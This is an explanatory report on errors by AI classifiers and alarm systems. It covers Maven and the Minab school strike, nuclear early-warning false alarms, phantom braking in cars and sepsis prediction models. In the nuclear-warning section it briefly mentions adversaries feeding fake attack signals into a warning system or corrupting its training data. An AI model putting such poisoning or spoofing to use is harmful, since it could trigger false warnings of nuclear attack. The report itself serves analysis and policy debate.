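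The early accuracy figures also don't show whether Maven's errors caused civilian deaths in Somalia. Its error rates in new terrain are a weaker explanation there than elsewhere, because its models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Still, Kraus's statement that more than half of the detections were wrong comes from an account of Maven's early use there. It is unknown whether any of those wrong detections led to a strike.

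The investigation concludes, more carefully, that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to anyone who cites Somalia as a success. But the figures don't show that Maven failed to reduce harm either, because other factors also affected the number of deaths, which might have risen even further without Maven.

Maven could also have added to the civilian deaths without misidentifying any targets. It was meant partly to find more targets faster, which is consistent with the rise in strikes. If the risk to civilians in each strike stays the same, twice as many strikes kill about twice as many civilians. To separate this effect from classifier errors, we would need a list of the strikes that used Maven, with the label it gave each target and what investigators later found there.

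### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls differ. In March, Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN fact-finding mission later put the total at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

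Many people blamed AI within days. The Pentagon has still not published its investigation, but officials involved in it have told reporters what it found, and their account starts with an old database entry.

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for games. An American intelligence analyst noticed and logged changes at the site in 2019, but the official target database continued to list the building as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the analyst's tool was not linked to the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

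In February 2026, that listing went into Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and the system returned the site as a recommended target for the first day. The site then went through the usual human reviews. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, confidence in the military classification remained high at every stage.

Old imagery doesn't fully explain why nobody noticed. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the images were seven years old. If so, they were from about 2019, when the walls and the playground were already there. They probably contained enough evidence to raise doubts, but either nobody looked for it or nobody recognised it.

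Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the compound was a fixed target of the kind people select long in advance, and had probably come from a list compiled over decades. The military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare old and new satellite images, and even a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

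The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times six months later also blamed the outdated record, but they added that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work.

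Although their headlines suggest more disagreement, both accounts say that people created the wrong label and failed to correct it, and neither describes a classifier misidentifying an image of the school as a military building. They disagree about whether staff would have checked the record more carefully without Maven. The later account deserves more weight on this point because it comes from officials with direct knowledge of the investigation, while Albergotti's sources spoke within three weeks of the strike. But those officials are anonymous, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it isn't clear why staff expected Maven to catch outdated information.

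Other causes might have been enough on their own. Planners had to approve more than 1,000 targets within days. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. But the short deadline is hard to separate from the software, because Maven cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. CSIS says the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours were ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven. Without it, the school might not have been on the first day's list, or the planners might have had just as little time and fewer tools.

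Sources also disagree about what the AI in Maven was doing. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into the platform, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says that Claude's job was to scan and summarise documents, and that such models are far from capable of making targeting decisions. In either case, if a program gives high priority to a building that is wrongly listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, it has processed the record correctly, even though the record is false.

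On the present evidence, no classifier misread its input at Minab. The error was in the database, so retraining Maven's recognition models or raising their thresholds would have made no difference. The reported failure involving AI is that people expected a check the software wasn't performing. This conclusion could change if the Pentagon's report shows that a vision model examined recent images of the site and confirmed it as military. Albergotti notes that reviewers could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but says it is unclear whether anyone did.

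The UN mission could assign responsibility without settling the role of AI. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

### Misidentification without machine learning

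Armed forces misidentified targets long before they used machine-learned classifiers. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. It applied engineers' rules about how such missiles fly. Britain's inquiry found the rules too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat Iraq posed. The engineers had tried not to miss any missile, so their rules also matched a friendly plane, as can happen when a classifier's threshold is set too low.

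Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

A more recent case had other causes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets over the Red Sea, destroying one F/A-18 and narrowly missing another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and attributed it to miscommunication and oversights, which resulted from rushed training and failed equipment.

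People also misidentify targets without a targeting program. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Kraus writes that Maven played no part in the strike, and that one member of the Maven team later argued the ten would have lived if the project's AI for drone cameras hadn't been delayed. Nobody can test that claim, and the early Maven models give little reason to believe it. But it is fair to compare classifiers with human analysts, who were wrong about 15% of the time in the tests. A classifier could make many mistakes and still be an improvement on people working alone.

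No learned classifier has been blamed in the findings published so far on the American jets lost to friendly fire in 2026. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* reports that investigators suspect a Kuwaiti pilot of firing on three F-15Es by mistake in March. An F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December because of what US Central Command calls "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The full investigation into the F-16's loss is still under way.

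## Could an AI classifier cause a false warning of nuclear attack?

A learned classifier could produce a false warning of nuclear attack. Such a false alarm could do more harm than any mistaken strike, because a government that believes nuclear missiles are on their way may launch its own before they land. Whether the warning reached a president would depend on the checks between the sensor and the decision to launch, and some proposed uses of AI would weaken those checks.

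### How missile warning works

The United States and Russia detect missile launches with infrared satellites and ground radars. The satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine within seconds and follow the missile while the engine burns. The radars track the missile independently once it rises above the horizon. The two respond to different physical effects, so something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) puts the whole flight at between eight and 35 minutes.

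In the United States, a satellite detection triggers an alert at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes how analysts then check that the detection is genuine, that radar confirms it, and that the computed path and target are right. They pass the threat to military and political leaders only if they judge it real. Those leaders would have about 15 minutes to respond to an intercontinental missile.

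Russia handles warnings in a different order. An automatic warning goes to the leadership, while an officer on duty reports it through a separate channel and can argue that it should go no further. A false alert therefore starts closer to the people who decide on a launch.

### Three false alarms

None of the three best-known nuclear false alarms involved a machine-learning model. An October 1980 US Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater covers the two American ones.

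On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter jets took off while officers assessed the threat. Within minutes, the officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. The computers processed the data correctly, but it was false, much like the database entry that listed the school in Minab as a military building.

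On 3 June 1980, displays at American command posts showed missiles heading for the United States. The numbers kept changing, and the displays at different posts disagreed. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors had detected no missiles. NORAD constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty chip in the communications equipment had replaced some of the zeros with other digits. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later. Better detection could not have prevented either alarm, because the error arose after detection.

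On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) attributes the error to unusual sunlight passing through clouds.

Only the 1983 alarm resembles a classifier misreading its input. A working sensor detected real light, and the system misclassified it. Sankaran quotes Petrov as later recalling that the satellites had reported the launches "with the highest degree of certainty". The Air Force's missile-recognition program also had high confidence on unfamiliar input. The five reported launches were probably weaker evidence than they seemed, because one unusual alignment of sun, cloud and satellite could have caused all five reports.

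Petrov said he doubted the alert because the system was new, he had a gut feeling, and he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. A classifier that scores flashes of infrared light can't use the last reason, which is about strategy. That reason can also fail, since an attack on a few command centres, or an unauthorised launch, might involve only a handful of missiles.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

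No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so an AI classifier cannot be trained on recordings of a real attack. It could still learn to recognise a rocket launch from recordings of rocket heat in missile tests, space launches and conventional wars. For missiles with few test flights, Hruby and Miller expect developers to add simulated data based on the physics of rocket combustion. They consider such data a poor substitute for real recordings, especially for hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre in flight.

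Deciding whether a launch is part of a nuclear attack is much harder to learn, because every example of such an attack has to be invented. A model trained on these examples may learn what its designers expect an attack to look like. It would probably have given a very high score to the 1979 test data, which was designed to look like an attack.

Nobody can test how often a classifier would detect a real attack, and even its false-alarm rate is hard to establish when it has to be extremely low. If false warnings occur at random, once a century on average, the chance of having none in N years is e^(−N/100), which falls to 5% after about 300 years. A developer would therefore need about 300 years of recordings without a false warning to be 95% confident that the rate was below one a century. Forty years of recordings without one would only rule out, with the same confidence, rates above about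 one in 13 years.

The recordings would also come mostly from peacetime. Messmer argues that the difference between peacetime and crisis data is one of the main obstacles to using AI safely here. This table applies the base-rate formula to invented figures to show how much that difference could matter. It assumes a system that detects every attack and normally gives one false warning in ten years.

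| Situation | Chance of an attack | Chance of a false warning | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| One day in a severe crisis | 1% | 0.027% | 97% |
| The same day, with false warnings 100 times as frequent | 1% | 2.7% | 27% |

Leaders could dismiss almost any warning in an ordinary year. In a crisis, the right response depends on how often the system gives false warnings while armies are moving missiles, jamming radars and perhaps firing conventional weapons. That rate can't be measured in peacetime. Even if a warning is 97% likely to be real, a country that retaliates has a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

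### The case for AI in early warning

Supporters mostly want AI to reject false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the American arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Agahi also suggests that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, and look for odd patterns that point to a broken sensor. A program that looked for such patterns might well have caught the 1980 fault if it had also monitored the messages between command posts, because the missile counts were changing in ways that made no sense.

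Hruby and Miller add that future networks may have too many sensors for people to compare their readings in time. They think AI would probably make nuclear war less likely if it were used with today's satellites and radars and its risks were managed. They are less sure about AI combined with more advanced sensors. If those sensors could also find mobile missiles before launch, countries with small arsenals might fear losing their weapons and adopt a policy of firing on warning.

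Messmer argues that a model that recognises patterns faster than people could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because faster software can shorten the analysts' work, but radar still can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Sankaran expects only small gains in speed because the American system is already highly automated.

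A larger gain in time would require warning leaders before radar confirms the launch. Hruby and Miller describe this option for a launch from a site where satellites had already detected preparations. If radar then failed to confirm the missile, leaders could reconsider. But until the radar result came in, they would have only a warning that might be no more reliable than the Soviet one in 1983.

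A model that combines satellite and radar data into a single score could make radar a weaker check on satellite warnings. A strong infrared signal from the satellites might outweigh an empty radar screen, and analysts who saw only the score wouldn't know that the sensors disagreed.

Sankaran proposes a different use, an algorithm trained on past false alerts to look for evidence that a new alert is false. This would give a frightened leader a reason to wait. But the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had three different causes, and a model trained on the first two would have learned nothing about sunlight reflecting off clouds, which caused the third. Leaders could also ignore a real attack if the algorithm wrongly classified the alert as false. A country with missile submarines at sea would be less vulnerable to that mistake because it could still retaliate.

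### The case against

Critics worry most about how people will act on the model's answer. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argues in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI will leave commanders less time for judgment. He also expects leaders under stress to trust a machine over their own judgment, although AI systems are known for giving wrong answers in confident language.

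Hruby and Miller support some uses but share part of this concern. They write that a person may find it hard to notice an error in the model's output, or to work out an independent answer in the minutes available. They wanted systems that people could understand and methods for testing them, and said in 2021 that neither existed. Messmer similarly writes that an operator can't easily inspect a neural network's reasoning. Petrov knew that the alert concerned five missiles and could ask whether that made sense, but an officer who receives only a score of 97% has no comparable detail to question.

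An enemy or a third country might also cause a false warning on purpose. Hruby and Miller describe how someone could feed the system fake signals of a missile attack as a diversion, or corrupt its training data. In the car-network experiments, false alarms were harder to provoke than misses, but a single false warning of nuclear attack could still be disastrous.

The two sides are often talking about different systems. A program that flags faulty sensors or gives analysts a second opinion leaves radar confirmation and human assessment in place, and the case for it is fairly strong. A program that sends warnings by itself, or merges all the evidence into one score, depends far more on a false-alarm rate that nobody can measure. Both sides rely on reasoning and a few historical alarms, because no government has published error rates for a learned model in nuclear warning.

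### What governments have said

Official statements show interest in using AI for early warning, but few give details. In 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that people should supervise missile detection instead of making each decision in it, according to Hruby and Miller. In March 2026, the current commander of US nuclear forces said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, as the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports. The commander was referring to the analysis of large data streams, which may or may not include missile warnings.

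Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for software that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into "confidence-scored alerts", preferably within two seconds. The alerts should work whether a person makes the decisions, a person supervises, or the process is fully automated. The request covers space and missile threats in general, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to automate nuclear warning. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is currently a low priority for the Pentagon.

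China has stressed the importance of improving its strategic early warning, according to researcher Alice Saltini's comparison of official discourse on AI, reproduced by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Hruby and Miller quote a Russian researcher who says Russia has long used automation in early warning but has never let it replace the human in the loop.

Promises to keep humans in control of launch decisions don't prevent a classifier from causing a false warning. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should take that decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). A leader could keep these promises and still choose to retaliate against an attack that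 existed only in a classifier's output. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams questions more generally how much human control means if leaders depend on AI to interpret warnings.

Britain, France and the United States have made a broader promise. In *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered for all three, they commit to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly covers early warning, but the promise still allows AI to produce the warning as long as people are involved.

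They were explaining why they hadn't supported a UN resolution on the subject, which they said gave too little weight to AI's potential benefits. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. Experts usually count early warning as part of those systems, but the resolution doesn't mention it. The Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

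No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* notes. A year later, 75 countries at a UN conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control of those weapons and warned about AI in nuclear command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

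## What do false alarms do in cars and hospitals?

Regulators and researchers have counted false alarms in cars and hospitals, though nobody can measure how often a learned model would falsely warn of nuclear attack. Most new cars brake automatically when their software predicts a crash, so a false alarm slows the car in traffic before anyone can check. Hundreds of American hospitals use a program that warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. A false alarm from this program usually sends a nurse or doctor to look at a patient.

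### How a car decides to brake

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road with a camera, a radar or both. A classifier labels the vehicles and people in the camera image, and the radar measures the distance to objects and how fast the car is closing on them. The software works out which objects are in the car's path, then divides the distance to each by the closing speed to get the time left before a collision. If that time is too short and the driver hasn't reacted, the car brakes. Honda's version first warns the driver with lights and sounds, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*.

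Deciding whether to brake is harder at high speed. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road, needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at the higher speed, the software must therefore recognise it from four times as far away, when it looks a quarter as tall in the image, and cannot wait for a clearer view.

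A bridge or an overhead sign can look like a stopped truck on radar, because both are large and the car closes on them at its own speed. Many car radars measure height poorly, so if the road dips or climbs, the bridge may seem to be in the lane. A camera's classifier may mistake the dark edge of a shadow across the road for the underside of a vehicle, though shadows don't reflect radar. Requiring both sensors to agree would prevent many of these errors, but the car would then miss real obstacles that only one sensor detects.

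Truck drivers have told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves have triggered false braking, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. On a curve, a guardrail is briefly straight ahead of the truck, though the road bends away from it.

### Investigations of unexpected braking

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has investigated several manufacturers over what drivers call phantom braking. It starts with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. These are three of the largest cases:

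| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Crashes | Reports of injury | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks, 2017–2022 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 | Still open in November 2026 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | Over 3 million | At least 1,294 | 47 | 93 | Upgraded in April 2024 |

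The Tesla case concerned cruise control and the driver-assistance systems Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, not automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes cars on fast roads with nothing ahead that typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

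Tesla had stopped using radar in these cars in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of the company's data was consistent with that change. Publicity also affected the number of complaints, which rose around the time of a recall, news stories and the opening of the investigation. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, although some owners may have stopped reporting the problem. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little danger to drivers, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

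The truck case is more serious. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) mentions one report with a fatality, although its table lists no deaths. The manufacturer, Daimler Truck, said the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. But Land Line reports that some trucks stopped completely in their lane.

Some of the trucks used a braking system called OnGuard instead of Daimler's own Detroit Assurance. NHTSA found far fewer claims about OnGuard on the same models from the same years. This suggests that much of the problem comes from Detroit Assurance itself and not just from difficult roads or nervous drivers. But OnGuard might also brake less readily for real obstacles, which a count of false alarms wouldn't show.

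In the larger Honda case, NHTSA counted more vehicles with a reported injury than with a reported crash, so at least 46 vehicles had a reported injury but no reported crash. Sudden braking can itself injure people in the car. Honda said some customers might not have understood the system's limits. Many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the fault or told them the braking was normal.

Owners also sued Honda over the system. In a statement printed by the Miami Herald (2026), Honda welcomed the jury's decision and said the allegations "did not reflect the common real-world performance" of its braking. That could be true even if the complaints were accurate, because 1,294 complaints from more than 3 million vehicles is fewer than one per 2,000 vehicles. The real number of false activations is probably much higher, since most drivers who have one won't file a complaint.

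NHTSA has also opened smaller cases. Its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports and three crashes. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* lists that case as pending, without a recall. NHTSA has also upgraded an investigation of the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, which involved 44 complaints, one crash and four injuries, according to Carscoops. The problem dates back to at least 2019, when Claims Journal reported more than 840 complaints, 14 crashes and five injuries involving the Nissan Rogue. Nissan offered a free software update.

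About 7% of the truck reports involved a crash, compared with none of the 25,900 Tesla reports. These reports don't show how often false activations cause crashes, because drivers who crash are more likely to complain. The 7% figure is therefore probably far too high for false activations in general. The Tesla reports show that brief slowdowns rarely cause crashes when a driver can override them.

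### What the US standard tests

In May 2024, NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a safety standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the standard mainly requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph if a collision with a vehicle is imminent.

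The standard also includes two tests for false activation. In the steel trench plate scenario, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across holes, which reflects radar strongly but is safe to cross. In the pass-through scenario, it drives between two parked cars. Both names come from NHTSA's original proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The test speed is 80 km/h, and the car fails if the system adds braking of 0.25 g or more, enough to slow it by about 5.5 mph each second.

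A car could pass both tests and still brake for shadows, bridges or overhead signs. It could also pass despite mild false braking, since slowing by 10 mph evenly over three seconds stays below the limit. A few test runs can't show whether a car brakes falsely once a year or once in ten years.

The version that the Federal Register published in November 2024 kept the false-activation tests, clarified the rules for warning signals, and corrected an error in a pedestrian test.

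On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking (AEB) requirement from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The change is still a proposal, as Perez (2026) makes clear in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes it sound final. The agency's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that AEB struggles at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

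FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking that a car can detect a fault in its own AEB. Changes related to false alarms remain possible, because NHTSA has asked for evidence on the dangers of unexpected braking, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

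The carmakers' trade group, which sued to block the standard in January 2025, argues that it would make cars brake unpredictably. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports the group's view that avoiding every test collision at up to 62 mph is unrealistic. The stopping distances partly support this argument, because a car that must decide whether to brake from 48 metres away has weaker evidence than one that can wait until it is 12 metres away. But carmakers also have a financial interest in a looser standard, and better sensors could improve the evidence. Safety advocates say the proposed delay to 2031 is unnecessary and puts road users at risk.

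### Crashes avoided

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents many crashes. The best evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership through which carmakers and NHTSA share data. Its January 2025 study of 2015 to 2023 models found that cars with AEB ran into the back of another vehicle about half as often as similar cars without it. The reduction was 46% for the oldest models and 52% for the newest. AEB reduced crashes with pedestrians by only 9%.

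The study counted only crashes in which the car with AEB hit the vehicle in front, so it left out any in which the car braked for a shadow and the driver behind ran into it. The net benefit is therefore somewhat smaller than the study suggests, but false braking would have to cause a very large number of crashes to cancel that benefit, and the NHTSA investigations give no sign of that.

NHTSA has estimated that FMVSS 127 would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Most of that gain would have to come from better AEB rather than from adding it to cars that lack it, because, according to Boursorama, the 20 carmakers that had voluntarily promised to install AEB were already fitting it to at least 95% of their vehicles by late 2023.

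### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

Hospitals want early warning of sepsis because delay can be deadly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of medical records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis using data from their medical records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

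In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients for each case found.

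The model found less than twice as many cases as the same number of random alerts would have. It also found few cases that doctors had overlooked. Only 183 of the septic patients it flagged hadn't received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 patients it flagged in total.

One reason may be that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert after the order gives little new information.

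### The newer version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The researchers set the threshold separately at each site so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases before they met the clinical definition.

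| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alarm precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The model separated sick from healthy patients best at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alarms were real there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common. The thresholds also differed greatly, so a hospital that copied another's could get far more false alarms or misses than it expected.

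The new version was better than the old one at every site and every threshold. At thresholds where the old version also detected 60% of cases, only 7% to 14% of its alarms were real. At Michigan, the detection rate rose from 33% in the 2021 study to 60%, with a false-alarm rate of about 17% in both studies. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and excluded different patients, so the actual improvement may be larger or smaller.

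The 60% detection rate also leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. The model can't score these patients reliably. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model detected about 42% of all the cases there. Doctors may have recognised many of the excluded patients without help, since they were already very ill when they arrived.

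False alarms look much more common if researchers count every score instead of every patient. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the new version, found the same contrast. About 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. According to the study, staff probably couldn't sustain that workload and might stop paying attention.

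Unlike the old version of the sepsis model, the new one still performed fairly well when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics or blood cultures. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs. But the study counted only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so it couldn't show how many untreated cases the model found or missed.

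Other sepsis models may be better. Wong and colleagues note that COMPOSER, Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System have generally had higher reported areas under the curve than Epic's new version. But those figures come from different hospitals, and performance varied so much among these four sites that only a test on the same patients could show which model is best.

### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

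A model can predict sepsis well without helping patients, for instance if doctors would have started treatment at the same time without it. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether Epic's new version reduced deaths.

There is some evidence that COMPOSER reduces deaths among sepsis patients. Boussina and colleagues reported in 2024 that after two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began using it, the in-hospital death rate for these patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, a relative fall of 17%. But they compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care could explain part of the difference.

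A randomised trial at MetroHealth avoided that problem. In 2019, Tarabichi and colleagues assigned emergency patients either to normal care or to care in which an early version of Epic's model alerted doctors and a pharmacist. Among the 598 patients analysed, the typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial was too small to show a reduction in deaths, but it suggests that even a model with many false alarms can help if someone is responsible for acting on its alerts.

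### How many false alarms are acceptable?

A hospital alert mainly takes up staff time if someone examines the patient before starting treatment. When 13% to 26% of alerts are correct, staff assess about four to eight patients for each case found, which takes roughly 40 to 80 minutes at ten minutes per assessment. Most hospitals would presumably accept this to start treatment earlier, even though the model wrongly flags up to 17% of patients without sepsis. They couldn't accept so many false alarms if every alert automatically started antibiotics, which have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria.

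A car needs a far lower false-alarm rate because it brakes without a person confirming the alarm first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million cars each drive 400 hours a year and would cause 5,000 rear-end crashes without automatic emergency braking (AEB). AEB prevents half of those crashes, but one in every 100 false activations causes a similar crash. The system would then cause more crashes than it prevented if it braked falsely more than 250,000 times a year, or once per car every four years. If the software makes ten decisions a second, that limit is about one false activation in 58 million decisions.

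How often cars can brake falsely before the harm outweighs the benefit depends heavily on how dangerous each false activation is. If only one in 10,000 caused a crash, the cars could brake falsely every 16 hours of driving before reaching that point. But few drivers would put up with that, and many would switch the system off, so the limit would then depend on drivers' patience rather than the number of crashes.

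Carmakers can therefore reduce the harm of a false alarm as well as its frequency. A car can sound a warning on fairly weak evidence and brake hard only when a crash is almost certain. Light braking requires an intermediate level of evidence, because the driver still has time to override it by pressing the accelerator. At highway speed, though, a car that waits until it is almost certain may no longer have room to stop.

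## How do people respond to alarms that are usually false?

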